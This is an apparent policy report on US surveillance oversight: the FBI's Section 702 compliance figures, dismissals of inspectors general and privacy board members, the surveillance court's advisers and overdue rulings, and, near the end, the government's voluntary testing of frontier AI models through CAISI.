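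The 98.6 per cent also leaves out searches that the FBI did not record as searches. One tool let users narrow results to one person's messages. Around August 2024 the division's lawyers learned of it and decided that each use counted as a new search, but the system had not recorded past uses, so nobody could say how many had lacked the required approval. In March 2026 the surveillance court also objected to search filters, in an opinion that the government had still not published in late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

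The review still provided useful evidence about the FBI's ability to police itself. The FBI's internal auditing office had three employees and three contractors for its national security work, and more than a dozen posts were vacant. The inspector general also declined to treat one good year as proof that the problem was over. Searches for Americans' information had fallen from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024, but Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that they then rose to 7,413.

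Access to records does not guarantee interviews with officials. Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's deputy director in March 2025, declined a voluntary interview. The inspector general decided not to try to compel him, mainly because he had held the post for only a small part of the period under review.

A right of access to records also does not guarantee publication. The inspector general sent a draft of the 2025 review to the department and the FBI, which checked its facts and decided what was classified. The office finished its first review of the FBI's role in Section 702 surveillance in 2012, but that review was secret. The public saw a redacted version only in 2015, after *The New York Times* sued for it.

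### Dismissal and money

An inspector general's right to records does little good if the president can easily replace the inspector general. The 1978 Act has never limited the president's reasons for dismissing one. In 2020, President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, who had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. A 2008 law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but the only reason he gave was that he had lost confidence in Atkinson. In 2022 Congress responded by requiring a substantive rationale with "detailed and case-specific reasons", Law & Crime reports.

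On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The White House told them by email, citing "changing priorities", and gave Congress no notice. Three days later he began dismissing members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including those at the Defense and State departments.

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate eight inspectors general whom President Trump had fired, although she wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious." According to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*, she found that they had not shown irreparable harm and that the president could have dismissed them again after giving 30 days' notice and a rationale. A notice requirement alone gives a court little to restore once the president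 has ignored it.

The ruling was also less final than that quotation suggests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Reyes postponed a formal decision on the merits and on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court sided with the president, and in July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

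*Slaughter* may not settle the inspectors general's case. The law in *Slaughter* limited the reasons for which the president could dismiss an official, while the Inspector General Act only requires him to give notice and explain himself. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York held that *Slaughter* does not apply to "inferior officers", who are supervised by other appointees, according to ABC News' *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*. Inspectors general are arguably inferior officers, but the New York case concerned a prosecutor, and the government said it would appeal.

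Inspectors general are also vulnerable through their funding. If they believe that the president's budget would substantially inhibit their work, the president must pass their objections on to Congress, but Congress need not act on them. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new limits on complaints to his department's inspector general. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties feared a chilling effect on whistleblowers and watchdog offices. Nearly a year later, former leaders of the council were proposing reforms to it (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*).

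Inspectors general's offices now seem to do less. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) found that those in cabinet departments issued 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than their average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown during that period probably explains some of the decline. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she now oversees. She has the same legal right to records as her predecessor, but she may be less inclined to use it.

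The Justice Department's inspector general was not among the 17, and the office still publishes unwelcome findings. In November 2026 Inspector General Don Berthiaume reported that professional misconduct complaints against department officials had risen about 54 per cent in two years, to 2,081, and that the 18 people who handle them might be too few, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*. A warning about workload is mild criticism, though, and a finding against the attorney general or the White House would be a harder test.

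## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

In July 2004 the September 11 commission recommended a board inside the executive branch to watch over civil liberties in all of the branch's work against terrorism, a broader job than that of an inspector general, who examines one department or agency. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later that year. Its members have a legal right to see secret records and must publish as much as secrecy allows. For about six years, one of them was a computer scientist. Since early 2025 the board has had only one member.

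### An overseer inside the White House

The original board was part of the Executive Office of the President. According to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.D.C. 2025), the White House edited the board's first annual report to Congress in 2007 without the members' knowledge. Officials made more than 200 changes and cut a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that might intrude on civil liberties. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits. He told Congress that July that "it simply was not possible to have independent oversight" while the White House treated the members as its own staff.

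Evidence of capture is rarely this plain. The public learned of the edits because Davis resigned. In August 2007 Congress took the board out of the White House and rewrote its statute.

| | 2004 law | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the Executive Office of the President, under the president's general supervision | Independent agency within the executive branch |
| Appointment | The Senate confirms only the chairman and vice chairman | The Senate confirms all five members |
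| Party balance | No rule | No more than three members from one party |
| Tenure | "At the pleasure of the President" | Six-year terms, with no clause on removal |
| Grounds for withholding records | National security; sensitive law enforcement or counterterrorism information | Covert action |
| Reports to Congress | At least one a year | At least two a year |

The new board had no members for more than four years. The old board's members left in January 2008, Presidents Bush and Obama were slow to nominate successors, and the Senate was slow to confirm them. Four part-time members took office in August 2012. The full-time chairman, David Medine, arrived in May 2013, about a week before newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

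### What the board can demand

Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000ee, the board may see any relevant record of any executive agency, including classified ones, and may interview any federal employee. The board decides what it needs. If it believes that an agency has unreasonably refused a request, it must tell the agency's head, who "shall ensure" that the board gets access. But the statute provides no penalty for an agency head who also refuses, and no way for the board to take the dispute to court.

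The board's right to classified records also applies only when "consistent with applicable law". That wording is weaker than the "all records" clause that the FBI's lawyers narrowed, and Congress did not extend its 2016 fix for inspectors general to the board.

The board cannot issue subpoenas, although members of Congress proposed giving it that power in 2007. A majority of its members may ask the attorney general to issue one, but only against a person or company outside the executive branch, such as a telephone company. The attorney general has 30 days to issue the subpoena or explain in writing why not, and must tell the two judiciary committees about any refusal. A court can enforce the subpoena once it is issued. The weakness is that the attorney general heads the department that includes the FBI, one of the agencies the board oversees.

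Congress added the exception for covert action in 2015. Before then, the board could at least ask about such operations. The statute now gives it no right to information about them, and the congressional committees are the main outside check.

The statute goes further on publication than the laws on committees and inspectors general. The board must write its reports in unclassified form as far as possible, put the rest in a classified annex, and make its reports public as far as classification and other laws allow. Its regular reports must include minority views and list proposals that the government carried out against the board's advice, so Congress should learn when an agency ignores the board.

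The board cannot declassify anything, however, so the agencies it reviews can still delay publication. In April 2021 Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich pressed the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence to release the board's work on CIA data collection. The CIA published redacted documents in February 2022.

### What its reports found and changed

The board's best-known report, published in January 2014, examined the NSA's collection of nearly all Americans' telephone records. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. After studying the classified details of cases the government had presented as successes, the board reported that it had not identified a single instance in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The Senate committee had tested the CIA's claims about harsh interrogation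 in much the same way.

The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the government's legal basis for the programme, did not authorise it. A federal appeals court agreed with that reading in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later. In the Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), eleven members of Congress call the board's report "instrumental" in the decision to end it. They were arguing in support of the board's dismissed members, and Congress also faced other pressures, including the court ruling and a separate review that President Obama had commissioned. The board took up the programme only after Snowden had exposed it, so its report shows that an overseer with full access can test claims that a secret programme has succeeded, but not that the board would have uncovered this one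 by itself.

Congress let the NSA obtain narrower sets of call records from telephone companies instead. In February 2020 the board reported that this replacement, which the NSA had already shut down, had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

The board judged Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, more favourably. In its July 2014 report, it found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, and unanimously judged the programme a poor tool for repressing dissent at home. The members were more concerned about "abouts" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from that target. The NSA stopped this in 2017, and Congress banned it in 2024.

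In September 2023 the board split three to two along party lines over the FBI's searches for Americans' messages. The three Democrats wanted Congress to require court approval for such searches. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, opposed that requirement and wanted the programme renewed with other reforms. In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie, and Congress instead tightened the FBI's internal rules. Both sides in that debate could read the board's published arguments, but the board could not make Congress adopt either view.

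### Lawyers and a computer scientist

The statute requires members to have expertise in privacy and civil liberties but not in computing. The five members who wrote the 2014 reports were all lawyers. The chairman hires the staff under rules agreed by the board and need not follow the usual civil service procedures, which should make it easier to recruit engineers. The board can also hire consultants and borrow employees from other agencies, including the ones it oversees. In 2016 it appointed its first technology scholar, the Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin.

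Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been the Federal Trade Commission's first chief technologist, joined the board as a member in 2018. A technologist who is a member can vote, question officials and publish a dissent, in addition to advising the other members as a staff technologist would. Surveillance disputes often depend on engineering details, such as whether narrowing a set of results counts as a new search.

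Felten's influence is hard to separate from his colleagues' because the board issues its reports collectively, but his vote is easier to trace. Without it, the board would have split two to two on the 2023 recommendation for court approval.

His presence did not guarantee a thorough inquiry. In 2020 the board completed a secret report on XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching intercepted internet traffic. The following year another member, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc, said publicly that it read more like a book report than independent oversight. The agency had given the board access, so by LeBlanc's account the board failed to make good use of it.

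### One member left

On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed the Democratic members, telling them to resign within two days or face dismissal. LeBlanc and Felten refused and were off the board within a week, as was the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The fifth seat was already vacant, which left only Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without one it cannot vote to adopt a report or open a new oversight project.

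The remaining staff could still publish. The board had adopted a policy for periods without a quorum in October 2024 and approved a new review of Section 702 that December. The review led to the board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which appeared on 2 April, shortly before the law was due to expire. It called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools, put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5 per cent, and warned that too few searches for Americans' information could leave threats undetected.

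Civil liberties groups dismissed the report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A board spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules that a full board had adopted. Supporters of the programme valued the report's detail. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, praised the report's account of how the 2024 reforms were working, including a rule that the FBI must now record each use of its search filter.

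The report's evidence deserves more attention than its authorship. The Board's staff cited the Justice Department inspector general's 2025 review to support their view that compliance was high, but that review had relied on the department's own lawyers, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. The staff also relayed the government's assurance that it was narrowly applying a new, broader definition of the companies that must assist with surveillance.

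The choice of figures also favours the programme. The executive summary highlights an 87 per cent fall in FBI searches for Americans' information between 2023 and 2025, although the number rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025. The summary does disclose that searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

Williams had already opposed court approval in 2023, when she was in the minority, so none of this proves that she changed her views to please the president. The dismissals removed the members who disagreed with her, and with them the minority views that Congress wanted the board's reports to include. An executive can therefore get a friendlier overseer by choosing which members stay, without pressuring any of them.

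The board still criticises agencies at times. A later staff report, listed on its *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity. The page also links to an op-ed in which Williams urged Congress to renew Section 702, an awkward position for the only person overseeing it for the board.

The government still has a use for the board. Under a presidential order, the board helps check the safeguards behind an agreement on transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States, and Williams discussed that role with a European commissioner in July 2026. Deeks argues that an overseer gains strength when the executive needs something from it, which would predict some protection here, but the Democratic members still lost their seats.

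### Whether the president could dismiss them

In 2007 Congress deleted the clause under which board members served at the president's pleasure, but it did not specify when a president could remove them. LeBlanc and Felten challenged their dismissals in a February 2025 lawsuit that depends on this omission. Their complaint alleged that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy.

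Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025. He accepted that the statute contains no express limit on removal but held that the board's structure and function clearly showed Congress had intended one. Congress had deleted the old clause, moved the board out of the White House, ended the president's general supervision, and introduced fixed terms and party balance. Walton ordered the government to treat both men as members and allowed the president to remove them only for cause.

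The government appealed. The Justice Department argued that the statute does not clearly protect members from removal and called it implausible that Congress had added such protection when it rewrote the law in 2007 (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

On 1 July 2025, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel suspended Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges reasoned that members who report only to the president are "principal officers", whom the president can normally dismiss at will unless Congress uses very clear language to prevent it. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit for officials who decide cases, such as members of a past commission on war claims, but the board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten warned that their removal would leave the board without a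 quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had let removals at other agencies stand during litigation despite similar warnings.

In 2007 Congress deleted the words "at the pleasure of the President", and both sides can use this to support their arguments. Congress presumably meant the deletion to change something, but it had written limits on removal for many other agencies and did not write one here.

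### The effect of *Slaughter*

The appeals court paused the case in October 2025 to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Walton had described the privacy board as modelled on the commission of 1935, and that comparison now weakens the argument for protecting the board's members from removal.

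LeBlanc and Felten must therefore show both that Congress implicitly limited their removal and that such a limit is constitutional after *Slaughter*. On the second point, they can point out that the board has little power, since it cannot make rules, fine anyone, bring cases or issue its own subpoenas. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the trade commission "unquestionably exercises executive power", but he also acknowledged that not every office created by Congress has such power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, neither of which much resembles an advisory board.

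*Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before dismissing her. That narrow ruling offers the privacy board little help, because Trump claimed cause for dismissing her but gave none for dismissing LeBlanc and Felten.

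Lower courts have begun to decide how far *Slaughter* reaches. In October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich applied it to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose members investigate accidents. She counted investigation as executive work, along with coordinating disaster responses, assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations, according to *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026) on RedState, a conservative news site. The privacy board's members will probably lose if investigation alone is enough to make a board executive, but they have a better chance if the safety board's regulations mattered to the ruling.

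Giving an overseer the power to issue subpoenas or impose penalties would make its right of access enforceable, but would also make it look more like the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president may dismiss at will. The privacy board's lack of these powers may be the best legal argument for its independence.

A November 2026 ruling suggests one way to reduce the problem. The appeals court upheld a law that forbids removing the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, without the approval of a separate advisory board. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026) explains that the president keeps ultimate control because he can dismiss the advisory board's members. But Trump had already dismissed six of the seven and had not replaced them, so nobody could approve the director's removal. Congress could protect an overseer's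 chief technologist in the same way. The privacy board's members cannot use this argument, since there is no official between them and the president.

The appeals court heard the privacy board case on 17 November 2026. According to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, the dismissed members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent by moving the board out of the White House and deleting the old clause. The judges had apparently not ruled by the end of November.

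Even a complete victory in court might not restore the board's quorum. Felten's term formally ended in January 2025, and Walton's order would have let him stay only until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If LeBlanc returned, he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum, and the president would still decide whether to nominate a third.

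## The surveillance court's cleared experts and its duty to publish

The president dismissed most of the privacy board's members, but he cannot dismiss the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court's 11 judges are ordinary federal judges with life tenure, whom the Chief Justice chooses from district courts around the country to serve part-time. The government needs their approval for much of its surveillance, which gives the court more power than a committee or board that can only ask questions. Its main weakness was that it heard only the government's account. In 2015 Congress tried to correct this by giving the court outside advisers with security clearances and by requiring the government to publish the court's important rulings.

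### A court that heard one side

The court mostly reviews applications to watch a particular person or organisation in the United States. A judge approves an application after finding probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court instead reviews the general rules once a year, including those for choosing foreign targets and for searching their messages, and the agencies pick the targets themselves.

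Judges also hear only one side when they approve an ordinary search warrant, because a suspect who knew of the application could destroy the evidence. But a defendant can usually challenge that warrant in open court later, while most targets of foreign intelligence surveillance never learn of it. Hearing only one side became harder to defend once the surveillance court was ruling on whole programmes. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) quotes President Obama describing the worry that a judge who "only hears one side of the story" may lean too far towards security.

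Outsiders could not check the court's reasoning either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions* records that John Bates, a judge on the court, acknowledged several "legally significant decisions that remain classified".

### The panel of outside advisers

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 created a panel of amici curiae ("friends of the court"). The presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeals court, the Court of Review, choose the members, who must have legal or technical expertise and be eligible to see classified information. According to The Intercept (2015), the first was Preston Burton, a defence lawyer known for representing accused spies. The judges therefore choose their own advisers, but the executive branch decides who qualifies for a clearance.

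The U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* requires the court to appoint an adviser when it thinks a case presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The court may also appoint one in any other case, for example to explain a technology. Routine applications to watch one person seldom raise new legal questions, so advisers take part in only a small share of the court's work.

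Advisers may see the applications, precedents and other material that the court considers relevant to their task. They cannot search an agency's files as an inspector general can, so they depend on what the government files and what the judge passes on. Even their appointment can be secret. The government classified the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISC Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020) as top secret and released a redacted copy during a lawsuit.

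Four of the ten people on the court's current list are technologists. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, Ben Johnson of Obsidian Security and Robert Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, joined in 2018. Wayne Chung of BlueVoyant and Jason Garman of Kyrus, two security companies, joined in 2021. But being on the list only makes them available, and the law does not require the court to consult a technologist, even in a case about software.

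### What the 2024 renewal changed

When Congress renewed Section 702 in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), it made advisers more likely to take part in the yearly review but narrowed what they may do in it.

| | 2015 law | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of Section 702 | Adviser required only for a novel or significant question | Adviser required unless the court finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay |
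| Expertise for that review | Legal or technical | Both civil liberties and intelligence collection, as far as practicable |
| Issues the adviser may address | No express limit | Only those the court identifies |
| Whose privacy the adviser's legal arguments defend | Individuals in general | "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents |

The limit on issues could matter a great deal because an adviser may notice a problem that neither the judge nor the government has raised, and the 2024 wording gives the adviser no clear right to argue it. Advisers also have little time, because a court that appoints one must normally decide within 60 days of receiving the government's rules. An adviser who arrives on day 30 has at most a month.

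The 2024 act also requires the court's presiding judge to assign a lawyer to examine each application for surveillance of an American and report weaknesses in the evidence. Because the lawyer reviews the application but not the FBI's files, this check would probably have missed most of the errors in the Carter Page case.

Twelve congressional leaders may now also attend the court's proceedings, and each may send up to two aides. Under the U.S. Code, the attorney general, whose department argues the government's side, sets the procedures for those aides.

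### What advisers have achieved

The clearest example of an adviser's influence concerns checks on people who want to enter the United States. The government checks some of them against Section 702 messages, and the results may reveal the name of an American they have been in contact with. An adviser raised this risk with the court. The NSA now generally passes on information about an American in these checks only if it is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and the agency reasonably believes it contains significant foreign intelligence.

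The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the limits followed the adviser's intervention, and objects that they may go too far. The post argues that if intelligence files link a traveller to an American drug smuggler, border officials may need the smuggler's name. Because its author dislikes the limits, there is no obvious reason for the post to exaggerate the adviser's part in them.

This may not be typical. In a Yale Law Journal note on the panel's first six years, Chin found that advisers had not substantially delayed intelligence collection but that, on the available record, they had done little for privacy and civil liberties. Chin proposes a permanent special advocate who would argue against the government and also monitor surveillance after the court approves it. The advocate would differ from an adviser largely in being able to take the initiative, since an adviser answers the judge's questions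 and cannot appeal the judge's decision. Congress considered and rejected an advocate in 2015.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* warned that compulsory advisers could interfere with the court's control of its own procedures and conflict with constitutional rules on who may appear before federal courts. The exceptions that let a judge decline an adviser reduce the first risk but leave the remedy partly to the judge's discretion.

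### The duty to publish

Under the 2015 act, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* also requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the attorney general, to review for declassification any ruling that contains a significant interpretation of the law and to publish it "to the greatest extent practicable". The director may black out passages. If publishing even a redacted version would endanger national security or properly classified sources or methods, the director may withhold the ruling but must publish the attorney general's unclassified summary of its legal reasoning.

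Congress set no deadline for the review in 2015. In 2024 it gave the director 180 days from the start of the review, but it did not say how soon after a ruling the review must start. The section contains no penalty for delay and gives nobody an express right to sue. The Justice Department must send the secret version to the congressional intelligence and judiciary committees within 45 days.

The government followed the publication rule in 2025. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court approved that year's Section 702 rules on 18 March, and the government published the opinion on 12 September, 178 days later. The opinion was convenient for the government to publish, because the court noted that recent reforms seemed to be improving the FBI's compliance.

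### The missed deadline of 2026

On 17 March 2026 the court approved Section 702's rules for another year but objected to filters that narrow search results. According to press reports that IBTimes UK summarised, the filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law had required since 2024. The court held that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to searching for that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. In 2024, Justice Department lawyers had reached the same conclusion about an FBI tool.

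Congress was then debating whether to renew Section 702, and the government was promoting its compliance record. A fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling gave the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9 per cent, and none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's criticism. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, later claimed a rate above 99 per cent "per the FISA Court itself". Jake Laperruque objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that such claims leave out searches that nobody logged. The inspector general's figure of 98.6 per cent has the same gap.

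Senators who had seen the opinion tried to get it published before the vote. On 13 April Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the court had found "major compliance problems". At the end of the month he wanted a short extension of the law but accepted 45 days in return for a letter asking the government to release the opinion (The Intercept, 2026). Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the intelligence committee, signed the letter, which asked for publication within 15 days. Cotton had objected to putting the demand into the extension itself, so the government was not legally bound by the letter and ignored it.

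On 3 June Wyden left a classified account of the findings in the Senate's secure office and urged senators to read it before the vote, but voters could not read it. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but the lapse put little pressure on the government because the court's March approval lets collection continue until March 2027.

In July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that he expected the opinion to be published before the statutory deadline. According to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the government's own public documents count the 180 days from the ruling, which would put the deadline on 13 September. The government published neither the opinion nor a summary. In *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, Baratta (2026) held Jay Clayton responsible,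 who had become Director of National Intelligence in late July.

Even if the statute counts from the start of the review, as the government might reply, the 180 days ended by 27 October. Cotton and Warner's letter of 30 April, which The American Prospect quotes, described the review as already under way.

On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, now a senator, demanded the opinion and asked the government to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November. EPIC had already requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for records. Clayton's office agreed on 15 October to handle the request quickly but then ignored two enquiries about the request's progress. EPIC sued the office on 24 November.

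*US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the opinion was still secret on 28 November. By then, supporters of Section 702 were trying to attach its renewal to a larger bill, perhaps the annual defence bill. Congress could therefore renew the programme before the public learns what the court found wrong with it. Until the opinion is released, the public also will not know whether the court appointed an adviser for the 2026 review, as the 2024 act normally requires, or what any adviser argued.

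### The case for withholding

The government has not publicly explained the delay, but it could make a reasonable argument for secrecy. A ruling on search tools may describe how the NSA, the CIA and the FBI store and sort intercepted messages, and foreign targets could use those details to avoid collection. Heavy redaction might make the published version misleading. The Justice Department is also reportedly appealing, and officials may not want to publish a ruling that a higher court could reverse.

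These points justify redacting the ruling better than withholding it entirely. The FBI filter's existence is already public, since the inspector general and the privacy board have both described it. Cotton and Warner, whose committee had access to the ruling, thought the government could publish it while protecting sources and methods. Congress provided for a summary of anything too sensitive to publish, and the statute has no exception for appeals. The summary need only cover the legal reasoning, as far as national security allows.

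One favourable opinion published on time and one critical opinion withheld do not prove that the criticism caused the delay. The leadership of Clayton's office changed twice between May and July, which may have slowed the review. But the law lets the government keep outsiders from knowing the reason for a delay, which is a defect whatever the motive.

### What would make the duty binding

The 2026 case suggests that a duty to publish needs a deadline that outsiders can calculate. Counting from the date of a ruling would work, because the Section 702 review happens every year and members of Congress learn of it quickly. Counting from the start of an internal review would work poorly, because the government controls when that review starts and does not have to announce it.

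Somebody must also be able to enforce the deadline. EPIC had to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified records, so it could win a faster answer without getting the full opinion. In March 2026 a judge ordered the FBI to hand over records of Section 702 violations to the Cato Institute. The FBI finished its review within five days but held the records for more than two weeks after that, and it withheld 14 pages in full on security grounds, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Congress could instead give requesters a right to sue under the publication law itself, and have a judge read the secret text in private to decide whether a redacted version or summary is possible.

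The government should also face a penalty for delay. A company that refuses to hand over communications under Section 702 risks a fine of $250,000 a day (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026), while officials who withhold a ruling about the same programme risk only bad publicity. Congress could forbid the court from approving the next year's rules until the government has published the last significant ruling or a summary. That might be too severe, because the public would lose useful intelligence over a late document, and Congress would be tempted to waive the rule. A milder version would require a named official to explain each month's delay to the court in writing.

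Who controls publication may matter most. The director reviews rulings that may criticise agencies in his charge, and the attorney general, whose department includes the FBI, would write the summary of a ruling against the FBI. The judges could instead write a public summary when they sign the secret opinion, and the executive could have a fixed time to object to particular sentences. Judges tend to defer to the executive on what would harm security, so officials would still win many of these disputes. But they would have to object line by line and could no longer block publication by doing nothing. The court's advisers already hold clearances and know the case, so they could help draft the public version.

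## Voluntary model testing by the US government, 2024 to 2026

No federal statute requires an American AI company to let the government examine its models, so the government's testers see only what companies agree to show them. By contrast, the surveillance court can refuse the government's applications, and a congressional committee can cite a law that entitles it to information. A small centre in the Commerce Department has tested frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, since OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024. In June 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its results.

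### What the companies agreed to

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their release. It would work with the companies on research into measuring capabilities and risks, and give them feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could withhold a model without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did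 not include every frontier developer.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan.

NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives some of the testing terms. Developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who meets only refusals cannot measure what the model would do for someone who got around them. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. The announcement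 does not mention how much time testers had, whether they could inspect training records or internal logs, or who approved publication.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page was gone by 11 May. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order on AI.

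### What the public learned from 40 evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to that month has only four reports on tests of particular models. Two came from joint pre-release tests with Britain's equivalent institute, before the American institute changed its name. The other two covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of the remaining entries are guidance for developers, research agreements and papers on how to measure AI systems.

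Testing DeepSeek's models did not put any access at risk, because the models are open-weight. Anyone can download and run them, so the company had no permission to withdraw. The findings were also welcome in Washington. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI judged the newest of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the leading American models.

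The centre published very little about American models. It could not reasonably review unreleased products it had received in confidence, but many of those products have since gone on sale, and it could have published at least a short account of its tests on them. The unpublished tests may still have done some good, because the companies received feedback and officials learned what the models could do. But very few results had reached the public before the June halt ended their publication.

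### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos had proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Its third section assigns the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, and gives them 60 days. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

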